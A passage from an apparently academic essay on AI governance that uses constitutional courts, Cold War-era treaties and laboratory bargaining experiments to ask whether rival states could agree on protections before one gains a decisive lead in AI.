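The bargain behind a court is tested most when one side becomes strong enough to rewrite it. All the governments in the table below except Poland's had very large majorities, but they did not all treat their courts the same way.

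| Election | Winners' share of seats in the main house | Share needed to amend the constitution | What happened to the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, 1994 | 72%, two parties | Two-thirds | It struck down major laws, and the government complied |
| Hungary, 2010 | 68% | Two-thirds | The government enlarged it, filled it and cut its powers |
| Poland, 2015 | 51% | Two-thirds | The government took it over without amending the constitution |
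| South Africa, 2004 | 70% | Two-thirds | It kept its powers |
| Mexico, 2024 | 73%, three parties | Two-thirds | The government shrank it and made its justices stand for election |

Hungary's communists and their opponents agreed on a constitutional court in 1989, when neither side knew who would win the first free election. Anyone could ask the court to review a law. A committee with one member from each party nominated the judges, and parliament elected them by a two-thirds vote. These rules made sense as long as government and opposition had to cooperate to reach two-thirds. In 2010, Fidesz and a small ally won more than two-thirds of the seats with 53% of the vote.

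Fidesz first gave each party a share of the committee that nominates judges to Hungary's Constitutional Court to match its share of seats in parliament, which gave Fidesz control of appointments. In autumn 2010 the court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay, and parliament responded by removing most of the court's power over tax and budget laws. Parliament then enlarged the court from 11 to 15 judges and wrote a new constitution that ended the right of anyone to challenge a law before the court. In 2013 parliament repealed all the court's rulings from before the new constitution took effect. By then, Fidesz had chosen most of the judges.

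An earlier Hungarian government also had the votes to do this. The Socialists and liberals who governed from 1994 held 72% of the seats, but when the court struck down important parts of their austerity programme in 1995, they complied. Neither party had two-thirds alone, so each could stop the other from attacking the court. The coalition also raised the majority needed to begin writing a new constitution to four-fifths. But that rule could itself be repealed by a two-thirds vote, and Fidesz later repealed it that way.

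Poland's court had survived a change of regime largely by luck. The judge and legal scholar Lech Garlicki tells its history in Pasquino and Billi's collection. General Jaruzelski's government created the court on paper in March 1982, three months after imposing martial law. Garlicki calls it a decoration at that stage. Parliament could overrule it by a two-thirds vote, and the Communist Party controlled more than 90% of the members. That year a group of East German party members warned the Polish leadership in a letter that such a court could be the first step towards destroying communist rule. The court heard its first case in 1986 and unexpectedly ruled against the government. For the next three years it kept mostly to technical questions about regulations, which earned it allies in parliament and a reputation that helped it survive the fall of communism.

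After 1989 parliament could still overrule the court with a two-thirds vote, and it did so eight times before the 1997 constitution ended this power. An absolute majority in the lower house chose the judges, so a dominant party could easily have packed the court. None did, because power changed sides at each of the four elections from 1993 to 2005, and each new majority arrived just as several seats fell vacant. The 1997 constitution also gave judges single nine-year terms. Garlicki thinks politicians understood by then that power would keep changing hands and may well have wanted insurance against losing it. However, they still let a bare majority choose the judges.

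In October 2015, Law and Justice became the first party since the end of communism to win a majority in Poland's parliament on its own. The outgoing coalition had just elected five judges to the constitutional court, two of them to seats that would not fall vacant until after the new parliament had met. The president, who came from Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of the five, and the new parliament elected five of its own. The court ruled that three of the original five elections were valid, but the president still did not swear in those judges. Parliament passed a law requiring 13 of the 15 judges to sit in most important cases. The court struck it down in March 2016, and the government refused to publish the judgment. At the end of that year the court president's term expired, and a judge chosen by Law and Justice took over.

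Law and Justice was far short of the votes to amend the constitution, but it could take over the court without them because it controlled the appointments, the procedural law and the official journal where judgments must appear. The outgoing coalition had also weakened its case by trying to fill two seats too early. When Law and Justice lost its majority in 2023, the court consisted entirely of judges it had chosen, and the next government had to contend with them. Taking over a court can therefore also be a kind of insurance against losing power, though this is closer to Hirschl's account, in which parties rely on friendly judges, than to Ginsburg's.

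Mexico's Supreme Court lasted through thirty years of competitive politics. In 2024 Morena, the party of the outgoing president Andrés Manuel López Obrador, and its allies won a landslide and used their majority to amend the constitution. The amendment cut the court from eleven justices to nine and put every federal judge up for popular election. Seven justices were willing to strike down parts of it, but doing so required eight votes. The PRI had introduced the eight-vote requirement in 1994 to restrain the court, and in 2024 it helped protect a different ruling party from review.

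### South Africa's exception

When South Africa's white government and the African National Congress (ANC) negotiated in 1993, almost everyone expected the ANC to win the first democratic election, but they did not know by how much, or whether the transition would succeed. The two sides agreed on an interim constitution and 34 principles that the final constitution had to follow. An elected assembly would write the final text and pass it by a two-thirds vote, and a new Constitutional Court would check it against the principles. In 1994 the ANC won 63% of the vote, which left it a little short of two-thirds of the seats. The court rejected the assembly's draft in September 1996 and approved a revised one that December.

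This arrangement helped the weaker side because it settled the principles before the vote. The white government also controlled the army and civil service, while the ANC could bring the country to a halt with strikes and protests. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) argue in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* that protections for minorities last if they leave each important group better off inside the bargain than outside it. In South Africa, both sides had good reason to fear what would happen if the bargain failed.

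The final constitution also gave both sides something. It protected property, which mattered to those who already had it, and promised access to housing, health care and social security, which mattered to the ANC's poorer supporters. *The South African Constitutional Court and Socio-Economic Rights as 'Insurance Swaps'* (Ginsburg and Dixon, 2013) describes the social rights as part of such an exchange.

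South Africa's Constitutional Court kept its powers through thirty years of government by one party, the African National Congress (ANC). In 1995 it struck down proclamations by President Nelson Mandela, who publicly accepted the ruling. In 2002 it ordered the government to widen access to a drug that prevents mothers from passing HIV to their babies. The ANC won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2004 and could have weakened the court, as Fidesz later did in Hungary, but it left the court's main powers alone. In 2016 the court ordered President Jacob Zuma to repay public money spent on his private home, and in 2021, when he was out of office, it sentenced him to 15 months in prison for contempt.

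Several things help explain this. Judges serve one term, normally 12 years, and the president chooses most of them from a list drawn up by a commission of judges, lawyers and politicians from several parties. The court was also cautious. In disputes over social rights, it often asked whether the government's policy was reasonable instead of prescribing a policy of its own. Critics complain that this deference has left the poor without much of what the constitution promised them.

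ANC leaders could be fairly confident of beating other parties, but they may still have been uncertain which of them would control their own. Zuma defeated President Thabo Mbeki for the party leadership in 2007, and Cyril Ramaphosa's faction later defeated Zuma's. Each faction had reason to fear that its rivals would use the state against it. This is an inference from events and hard to prove, but it suggests that a dominant party may still want insurance if its leaders cannot trust one another. The court outlasted the ANC's dominance, which ended when the party lost its national majority in 2024.

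### Motives other than fear of losing

Pasquale Pasquino, who edited the 2009 collection with Francesca Billi, suspects that insurance theory generalises too much from France in 1974, and several contributors agree that it misses important motives. Garlicki doubts that the Poles who kept their court in 1989 wanted insurance, because it was too early to say who was the majority and who was the opposition. Solidarity's leaders wanted Poland to become a normal Western democracy, and West Germany and Spain both had constitutional courts. Poland's hopes of joining the European Union later added to the pressure.

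Christoph Schoenberger's chapter on Germany makes the more basic objection that politicians often don't understand the institutions they create. The West German opposition took years to discover that the constitutional court could be a useful weapon, so the founders can hardly have created it for that purpose. Schoenberger gives more weight to the collapse of the Weimar Republic, which left the founders distrustful of parliaments and of politicians like themselves, and to federalism, which had accustomed them to compromise. According to Sujit Choudhry, the Canadian government adopted the 1982 Charter of Rights to build a shared national identity and counter Quebec nationalism, and was not worried about losing an election. Hirschl had explained the same reform by the fears of a threatened elite, so the Canadian case can be read in more than one way.

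France itself provides a counterexample. In 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy, who did not expect to lose the next election, let people in ordinary court cases challenge laws already in force as unconstitutional. According to Troper, he wanted a visible reform and needed some Socialist votes for a larger package of amendments, which passed by two votes. He also wanted to limit the power of ordinary judges, who had become used to setting aside French laws that conflicted with international treaties. The new procedure made them send constitutional questions to the Constitutional Council first.

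Foreign pressure can also explain why countries far from Europe adopted Western institutions. Ginsburg suggests that small states such as Mongolia may do so partly for security, in the hope that the West will take an interest in their survival. But foreign influence worked better on countries that wanted something in return. Poland strengthened its court while trying to join the European Union and weakened it after joining. The European Commission began proceedings against Poland in 2017, but they did not restore the court's independence while Law and Justice governed.

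Public support better explains why a court survives than why politicians create one. Ginsburg thinks Mongolia's court had few defenders in its long conflict with parliament because it had done little for ordinary people. Its judges had decided they could not review decisions by the ordinary courts, which kept them out of most criminal cases. Korea's court took on police detention and free speech, and interest groups formed to bring cases to it. These supporters appeared after the court had started work, so its founders could not have counted on them.

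### Why some courts outlast the bargain

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of national constitutions last more than nine years. An earlier study, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, identifies ambitious leaders, often acting in a crisis, as the greatest threat. It proposes that strong enforcement can stop them and that adaptable rules can satisfy them, because a leader who can change a constitution legally has less reason to overthrow it. But adaptable rules can also be dangerous, as in Hungary, where the constitution was so easy to change that Fidesz could legally dismantle the checks on its own power.

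A high threshold for amendments helps only if the winning party has too few seats to meet it and the threshold covers everything the court needs to function. Hungary's threshold was too low for an electoral system that turned 53% of the vote into 68% of the seats. Poland's threshold did not cover the rules on how many judges had to hear a case. Taiwan has had the same problem without a dominant party. In December 2024, the opposition majority in its legislature required at least ten justices to take part in constitutional cases, then rejected all seven nominees for the vacant seats, leaving eight justices in office.

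Staggered terms slow a winning party's takeover of a court but do not prevent it if the party stays in power. With nine-year terms, a party that wins two or three elections in a row can replace most of the judges as their terms end. It is safer to divide the power of appointment among bodies that the winner does not control. Korea divides it among the president, parliament and Supreme Court, but this works only while the three answer to different people, because a party that captured all of them would choose every judge.

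Cautious rulings make a court easier to tolerate, as Stephenson's model predicts. France's Council made nationalisation more expensive but did not forbid it, whereas Mongolia's court tried to decide how governments could be formed and lost. But a court that avoids whatever matters most to the winner gives the loser little protection. Caution also does not help against people who ignore the law altogether. In 2001 Thailand's new constitutional court let Thaksin Shinawatra become prime minister, although the anti-corruption commission had found that he filed a false declaration of his assets. Five years later the army overthrew him and abolished the court along with the constitution.

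In the more successful cases, someone other than the judges could still punish the ruling party for attacking the court. In Hungary's 1994 coalition, the junior partner could withhold its votes, and the ANC had internal rivals and governed an economy that depended on nervous investors. A state that gained a decisive strategic advantage in AI would have no such partner or investors abroad, so its restraint might depend on rivals within its own leadership.

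## Treaties between rivals before and after a lead was clear

No court can force a powerful state to keep a treaty, so treaties are a closer comparison than constitutions for the United States and China. A treaty between great powers lasts only while each prefers it to leaving.

### Whether uncertainty helps states agree

The political scientist Oran Young argued that states agree on rules more easily when they cannot tell who will gain from them. The argument is part of a model of "institutional bargaining" that Young (1989), in *The politics of international regime formation*, applied to natural resources and the environment. A later article, *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young, 1991), distinguishes this "veil of uncertainty" from Rawls's veil of ignorance. Like AI contenders, states behind the veil of uncertainty know who they are but find it hard to predict how a set of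 rules will affect their interests over time.

Young took the idea from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan, who argued that the more general and lasting a rule is, the harder it is to predict whom it will favour. A country negotiating this year's fishing quota knows what it wants, but if it is choosing a method for setting quotas over the next fifty years, it cannot be sure which method will favour it, because its fleet may shrink in that time.

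*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives a reason to expect the opposite. Fearon was answering theorists who thought that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, not Young in particular. In Fearon's model, two states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt and then have to enforce it. If the states care a lot about the future, the deal is easier to enforce, as in other repeated games, but each state also has more to gain from holding out for the deal it prefers, since it will enjoy the advantage for longer.

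Suppose that, compared with no deal, each state would gain 5 a year from the worse deal and 6 a year from the better one. If both discount the future by 10% a year and don't settle at once, Fearon's formula gives an average delay of one year. At 2%, the average delay is five years. Fearon's examples of long standoffs include the dispute between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands, where any settlement would probably be permanent and each side knows exactly what it would gain or lose.

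Young and Fearon can both be right, because a state holds out only if it knows which deal favours it. If the better deal in the example were worth 1% more than the worse one, the average delay would fall to three months, even at a discount rate of 2%. If neither state could tell which deal was better for it, neither would have a reason to wait. A long-lasting agreement should therefore be easier to reach when the parties cannot predict who will gain.

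States can also make a treaty temporary. In the formal model of *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001), states are more likely to limit a treaty's term and plan to renegotiate it when they are less certain how it will divide the gains. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos, 2005) tested related predictions on a random sample of treaties and found that time limits are more common when states are more uncertain and more risk-averse. According to *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2016), over 80% of the economic agreements in a random sample of treaties had a time limit, as did just over half of the environmental ones.

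A time limit keeps a state from being stuck with a bad treaty, but gives it little protection against losing a race. Forethought points out that whichever side is stronger when the treaty comes up for renewal will get terms that reflect its strength, and that both sides may race to be the stronger one by that date.

### Six cases

The table compares six attempts by rival states to agree on the control of a new technology or territory.

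| Case | Who was ahead | What the states could foresee | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The US, the only country with the bomb | Each side expected to do well without a deal | No agreement |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No clear leader | Nobody knew what the continent's resources were worth | Still in force |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | The US and Soviet Union were close | Neither could be sure of reaching the Moon first | Still in force |
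| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states with nuclear weapons | Everyone knew who had the bomb | Still in force, with four nuclear-armed states outside it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | The US and Soviet Union were roughly equal | Both expected a costly arms race without it | The US left in 2002 |
| Deep seabed regime, 1970–1982 | The US and a few other industrial countries | It became clearer who would do the mining | The US backed the principles and refused the treaty |

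These six cases are a very small, non-random sample of well-known episodes. The seabed regime and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are useful partly because they seem to fit insurance theory poorly. The cases are also not independent, since the United States and the Soviet Union took part in all of them and the drafters of later treaties borrowed from earlier ones. Fearon also warns that states bargain seriously only when they think they could enforce the result. A list of treaties and serious negotiations therefore leaves out rivalries in which nobody thought a deal was worth discussing, which may include those most like a race for a decisive strategic advantage.

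### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946, a US government committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single state would end up with all of them if the system collapsed.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations, and Baruch made it much more favourable to the United States. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the first step would have been a survey of Soviet resources, while the Americans would have given up very little until later. The Americans could have learned what they wanted and then abandoned the process. Baruch also insisted that no state be able to veto the punishment of violators.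 According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), the United States would have begun to destroy its bombs only once the plan was in place. Robert Oppenheimer, the main author of the original proposal, called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect and each country would punish its own violators. In December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

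The United States had only a head start in atomic weapons when it refused to share, and the two sides disagreed about how long the lead would last. In 1944 two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. By 1946 many officials expected the monopoly to last much longer. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the bomb project, thought that Soviet industry was too crude and Soviet uranium too poor for a quick success. Stalin thought he could catch up, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005) would not accept a plan that might lock in the American lead even for a short time. In Yildiz's models of lawsuits, this kind of mutual optimism can also prevent a deal.

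The plan also faced other obstacles. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet military secrets, and the two governments were already quarrelling over eastern Europe and Iran. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. If so, the plan might have failed even with both sides holding the bomb, and the case cannot show how much the American lead mattered.

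Events in 1955 give better evidence that a leader may hold out because it is ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons by then, but the United States had many more. In a memo that Fearon quotes, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, which "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew that the arms race was costly and expected the Soviet Union to give way first. It didn't, and by the early 1970s it had more long-range missiles than the United States.

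### Antarctica and outer space

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica in the 1950s, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later. In 1959 these nine countries and three others signed a treaty that left every claim as it was. It banned military activity and nuclear explosions, and it let the signatories inspect each other's stations. Once it had been in force for 30 years, any state with a vote under the treaty could call a conference to review it.

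Forethought suggests that the signatories wanted this review partly because they did not know how valuable Antarctic resources would be, and that the clause arguably made the treaty possible. It cites no source for this, but the explanation fits Koremenos's results. The treaty's members spent much of the 1980s negotiating a convention that would have allowed mining under controls, until Australia and France turned against the idea. When the review date arrived in 1991, no state called for a review, and the members agreed that year to ban mining.

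The Antarctic Treaty has lasted well beyond its review date, but much of the uncertainty has lasted too. No company has mined Antarctica, and a state that broke the treaty to start mining might well lose money. A military contest on the ice would have been expensive, and inspectors could easily see whether anyone had built a base. Low stakes and easy verification explain the treaty's survival about as well as the veil of uncertainty does.

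The contest in space mattered more to the two superpowers. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and the first human, and in February 1966 it landed the first working probe on the Moon. An American probe followed four months later. President Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the agreed text in December. The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967, forbids states to claim the Moon or put nuclear weapons in orbit. American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, and the United States did not claim it.

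This is close to what insurance theory would predict. Each government had reason to fear that the other would reach the Moon first, they agreed beforehand that neither could claim it, and the United States kept to the agreement after landing there. But it gave up little by doing so. Owning the Moon had no practical use in 1969, and bombs in orbit would have been less accurate and more expensive than the missiles both countries already had. The treaty did not restrict those missiles or spy satellites, which both sides valued. States can also withdraw on a year's notice. The main terms had appeared in UN resolutions in 1963, so the negotiators had little left to settle.

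The 1967 Outer Space Treaty may face its real test if the Moon's resources become valuable. A 1979 treaty tried to make them the "common heritage of mankind", but neither superpower joined it. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets American companies own whatever they extract in space. The US government considers this consistent with the 1967 treaty because the companies would own the material and not the ground it came from. A leading country may therefore be able to comply with a treaty's wording and still take much of what the treaty once seemed to protect.

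### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Of the six cases, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty looks most like a deal between equals that collapsed when they stopped being equal. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to defend no more than two sites against ballistic missiles, later cut to one. Neither could shield its whole country, so each remained open to retaliation if it attacked the other. Forethought presents the treaty as an example of making betrayal less attractive by keeping both sides vulnerable.

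Fearon uses the arms negotiations to distinguish enforcing an agreement from settling its terms. During the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and without them the Americans considered most agreements unenforceable. The two countries managed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963 because each could detect the other's tests from a distance. Once spy satellites made it possible to count missile sites, the main obstacle was disagreement over how many defensive sites to allow, where to put them and which missiles to count. This supports Fearon's claim that states argue hardest over terms when they expect the terms to hold.

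The treaty had no expiry date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left the following June. By then the Soviet Union had broken up, and Russia's economy was a small fraction of America's. Russia objected but could do little to punish the United States. Russia renounced an arms-reduction treaty, but that treaty had never come into force, and Russia had signed a new, looser one with Bush weeks before.

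The United States was clearly ahead by the end of 1991 but kept the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for another decade, which is hard to explain if the motive simply fades as the lead grows. President Clinton called the treaty a cornerstone of stability, whereas George W. Bush had campaigned for missile defence. Bush justified leaving by the danger of missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, which the treaty had not been designed to address. The lead made it safe to leave, but the United States left only under a government that wanted missile defences.

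The treaty also hadn't required either side to give up much in 1972. Missile defences were expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them by building more warheads. The Americans switched off their only site in 1976, after a few months of full operation. The Soviet Union also violated the treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, and admitted the violation in 1989.

The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 shows that a leader may drop a restraint when its rival can no longer respond effectively. But even then the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage, because Russia, though much weaker, could still destroy it with nuclear weapons. The loser of an AI race might have nothing like that arsenal to protect it.

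### The deep seabed

Parts of the ocean floor are covered with lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In December 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that the seabed beyond national limits was the common heritage of mankind and that no state could claim it. The vote was 108 to none. The United States voted in favour, while the Soviet Union and its allies abstained. Twelve years later, when a conference adopted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the United States was one of four countries to vote against it.

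By then, American companies and their partners had tested equipment for collecting the lumps, so it was fairly obvious which countries would mine and which would only receive a share. The convention would have made mining companies sell their technology to an international competitor, limited how much they could produce, and given the United States no guaranteed seat on the council of the new seabed authority. Young's argument would explain well why the Americans accepted a general principle when its effects were hard to predict but rejected detailed rules once they could see who would bear the burden.

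However, the United States already had a fair idea of its interests before 1970. In 1969 it had voted against a resolution calling on states not to exploit the seabed until an international regime was in place. The 1970 declaration was not binding, and "common heritage" was vague enough for each government to interpret differently. Developing countries then asked for more. *The Common Heritage Principle* (Herber, 1991) notes that their campaign over the seabed, Antarctica and outer space was at times part of a wider demand for a "new international economic order" that would share the world's income more equally. The American government also changed when President Reagan took office in 1981. He ordered a review of the draft and replaced the senior negotiators.

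The United States could also get much of what it wanted without signing. Its navy cared most about freedom to pass through straits, which the government argued customary law already guaranteed. A 1980 US law let the government license American miners itself. Broadus and Hoagland (1984), in *Conflict Resolution in the Assignment of Area Entitlements for Seabed Mining*, describe how two systems for granting mining rights developed side by side, one under the convention and another, which might compete with it, among countries outside the convention. A leader with a workable alternative has less reason to compromise, however uncertain it is about the future.

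The convention also left almost all substantial policies for the new authority's members to decide later, which made the voting rules extremely important (Bräuninger and König 2000). A country that expected to lose those votes had good reason to stay out. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025) formally models a similar danger, in which an agreement already in force ends once one party becomes pessimistic enough about future judgments.

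The other countries eventually gave way. A new agreement in 1994 dropped the production limits and compulsory technology sales, and it guaranteed the United States a seat on the council. President Clinton signed the agreement, but even after these concessions the Senate has never approved the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences under the 1980 law.

The seabed case shows the risk of agreeing on broad principles and leaving the details until later. Bostrom's "common good principle" for superintelligence is about as vague as "common heritage", so contenders could all accept it today and disagree later about what it requires.

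### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, it was clear which countries had nuclear weapons. The treaty allows the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire them and accepts inspections of its civilian nuclear industry. In return, the treaty promises access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

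Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, before its first nuclear test. Together with the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, that makes nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared there might be by the 1970s.

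The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that rivals can reach a lasting agreement even after they know who is ahead. It required little of the leading states because it protected their advantage. Similarly, in some models of AI races, the leading state welcomes a pause because it protects its lead. The reasons that states without nuclear weapons agreed to the treaty are less obvious. Some relied on an ally's weapons for protection, some wanted help with nuclear power, and others came under pressure from the superpowers. A bomb would also have been very expensive for most of them.

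Many states without the bomb also had something to insure against, since they could not be sure that their neighbours would remain without it. Giving up the option to build one was worthwhile if the neighbours did the same and inspectors could check. The veil of uncertainty may therefore have helped the states that were behind to agree, even though everyone could see who was ahead. Smaller AI powers might accept mutual limits for the same reason, though these limits would not protect them from the United States or China.

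The leaders' own promise on disarmament has proved much weaker. The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but the end of the Cold War and separate deals between Washington and Moscow contributed more to this than the treaty did. None of the five has disarmed, and the treaty sets no deadline for doing so.

For its first 25 years, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's time limit gave the members without nuclear weapons some leverage. The United States and the Soviet Union had proposed a treaty of unlimited duration, but West Germany and Italy objected, and the final text left the members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. As part of the bargain, the nuclear powers agreed to aim for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiations finished on time, but the ban has never come into force,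 partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. The members without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty expire.

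## Experiments and simulated AI races

In a laboratory, an experimenter can control how much people know about their prospects when they choose a rule, and then observe whether they keep it once they learn their position. Historical cases rarely show how the same parties would have behaved if they had known more or less.

### Promises made before anyone knows who benefits

*The social contract in the lab* (Faillo, Ottone and Sacconi, 2015) reports an experiment with 332 students in Milan and Trento. Groups of four divided 60 tokens worth €0.50 each. Three active players each asked for 15, 18 or 20 tokens, and the fourth, who had no say, got whatever was left. If the active players all asked for 15, everyone got €7.50. If they all asked for 20, they got €10 each and the fourth player got nothing.

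Most of the groups first voted on a rule without knowing who would be the fourth player. They had ten attempts to reach a unanimous decision, and a group that failed would receive only the €3 show-up fee. All 69 groups agreed, and 63 chose the equal split. A random draw then assigned the roles, and each active player decided in private how much to ask for. The rule was not binding, and nobody could punish a player who broke it.

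Each student had a three-in-four chance of becoming an active player, so all three rules would have paid 15 tokens on average if everyone had followed them. The students' strong preference for the equal split fits MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument for a guaranteed share, but a wish to be fair would explain it equally well. The students also risked little by voting for a fair rule, because they could break it later.

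| Treatment | Students | Active players who kept the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No vote | 56 | No rule to keep; fewer than 5% asked for 15 tokens |
| Vote, then play in the same group | 72 | About half |
| Vote, then one active player changes groups; the new group does not know the newcomer's old rule | 88 | 39% |
| The same, but the new group knows the old rule | 116 | 44% |

Without a vote, about 74% of active players asked for 20 tokens. After voting and staying together, 37% asked for 20 and 46% asked for 15. A new calculation from these shares suggests that the fourth player could expect about 8 tokens after a vote and 2 without one. An unenforced promise therefore gave the loser some protection, but secured only about half of the 15 tokens that most groups had promised.

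Students who expected the others to keep the rule were much more likely to keep it themselves. Once the analysis controlled for these expectations, the vote had no further significant effect. Faillo and colleagues conclude that agreeing works by changing what people expect of each other. The students reported their expectations after choosing, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify their choices, although a statistical check found no sign of this. If governments behave the same way, a treaty could lose much of its influence as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating.

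Compliance was lower in groups with a newcomer, even though almost every group had voted for the same rule. Knowing the newcomer's old rule made no significant difference. The students apparently relied more on people who had taken part in the same vote. A president who inherits a treaty negotiated by a political opponent resembles the newcomer, though the drop in compliance was fairly small.

### How much of the wish for equality is insurance

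Someone who chooses an equal split before learning their position may fear doing badly or like equality. Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) separated the two motives in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* The figures are in the working-paper version, Hörisch (2008).

The 167 participants, all students in Mannheim, had to divide 12 units between a strong position and a weak one. Every unit they moved to the weak position lost half its value, so an equal split left 4 units for each. Students who already knew they held the strong position gave up 1.61 units on average. Others chose before a random draw decided which position they would get and which would go to another person. They moved 3.48 units on average. In a third version, students faced the same draw but nobody received the other share, so they had nobody else to be fair to. They still moved 3.07 units, almost nine-tenths as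 much.

Men moved almost the same amount alone (2.72 units) as with another person (2.81). Women moved 3.69 alone and 5.00 with someone else, so many of them seem to have cared about equality as well as their own risk. The result with no second person matters most for the argument about AI, because it shows that people will pay for protection against a bad position even when fairness plays no part.

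But the students insured themselves less than the bargaining models would suggest. By a new calculation, someone with logarithmic utility would move 6 units in this experiment, and someone with square-root utility would move 4. When choosing alone, 32% of the students moved nothing, as a risk-neutral person would, and only 4% insured themselves fully. If contenders are like these students, the gains from a deal would be closer to the square-root figures, or even lower. However, the students earned only about €16 each for the session, and people may gamble with a few euros but still be very cautious about their country's survival. The experiment therefore probably understates how much protection a threatened state would want.

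### When one side is likely to win

In *When Do Conflicting Parties Share Political Power?*, Battaglini and Mechtenberg (2015) gave one side a large advantage. Each group of six contained yellow and blue players, with a 90% chance that four were yellow. The group would vote on which colour should receive an extra five points per player. Before the vote, the yellow players chose between majority rule and a proportional rule, under which the computer picked one player at random and carried out that player's choice. If the yellows were the majority, the proportional rule cut their chance of winning from near certainty to about two in three.

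The yellow players chose to share power 12% of the time. This rose to 27% in a second version, when a blue player could respond to the result by giving up one point to take seven from every yellow player. It was 29% in a third version, when a blue player could end the game before the vote and leave the yellows with the lowest payoffs. A selfish blue player would never have used either power, since the player lost a point and gained nothing by doing so, but some blue players did use them.

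This was not insurance in the sense of the bargaining models, because the players could only win or lose the same five points, and even a very risk-averse yellow player would have done better with majority rule. Those who shared power without any threat were probably being generous or making a mistake. The odds also stayed at 90%, so the experiment cannot show whether less secure players would have shared more.

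Blue players punished a bad result more often under the proportional rule than under majority rule. Battaglini and Mechtenberg think the rule changed what the players expected to receive. A contender in the AI race that promised its rival a fair chance and then took everything might therefore anger the rival more than if it had promised nothing.

Comparing close rivals with unequal ones is a better test of whether the motive fades. *When parity promotes peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2013) describes an experiment in which two players could agree to toss a coin for a prize and avoid the costs of fighting over it. In theory, players of similar strength should accept the coin toss, and a much stronger player should refuse. The coin toss prevented some fights between similar players, but it also reduced fighting between very unequal ones. Some stronger players must have accepted even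 odds, so the willingness to compromise did not disappear as completely as the model predicted.

How players negotiate also seems to affect the likelihood of conflict. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2017), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, found that when players made their own demands, conflict was more likely if they were unequal in power. When they received a proposal from outside, the balance of power made no difference. An outside mediator might therefore help AI contenders most once one of them is clearly ahead.

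The danger of a close contest depends on what the players can do to each other. Abbink (2019) describes a laboratory arms race in which the better-armed player could strike and destroy almost all of the other's ability to earn or retaliate. A balance of power helped to keep the peace. Armstrong and colleagues found danger in races between known equals, but the two results are compatible because equality can discourage an attack and still encourage both sides to take risks with their technology. Abbink also found that deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's weapons, so secrecy could help, as it could in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

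### Voting for rules that punish

A binding institution usually needs a way to punish those who break its rules. In *Public Goods and Voting on Formal Sanction Schemes*, players with identical payoffs could vote on penalties for those who failed to contribute to a common fund. Some possible penalties would have made the problem worse, but most groups quickly learned to choose effective ones.

People find it harder to agree when they know they are unequal. Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues (2025) gave players different starting resources and let them vote for a costly system to punish those who contributed too little. The poorer players stood to gain from effective penalties, but supported them only when the inequality came from luck, not when the richer players had earned their advantage. A competitor that is behind in the AI race may therefore push harder for penalties if it thinks its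 rival's lead is undeserved.

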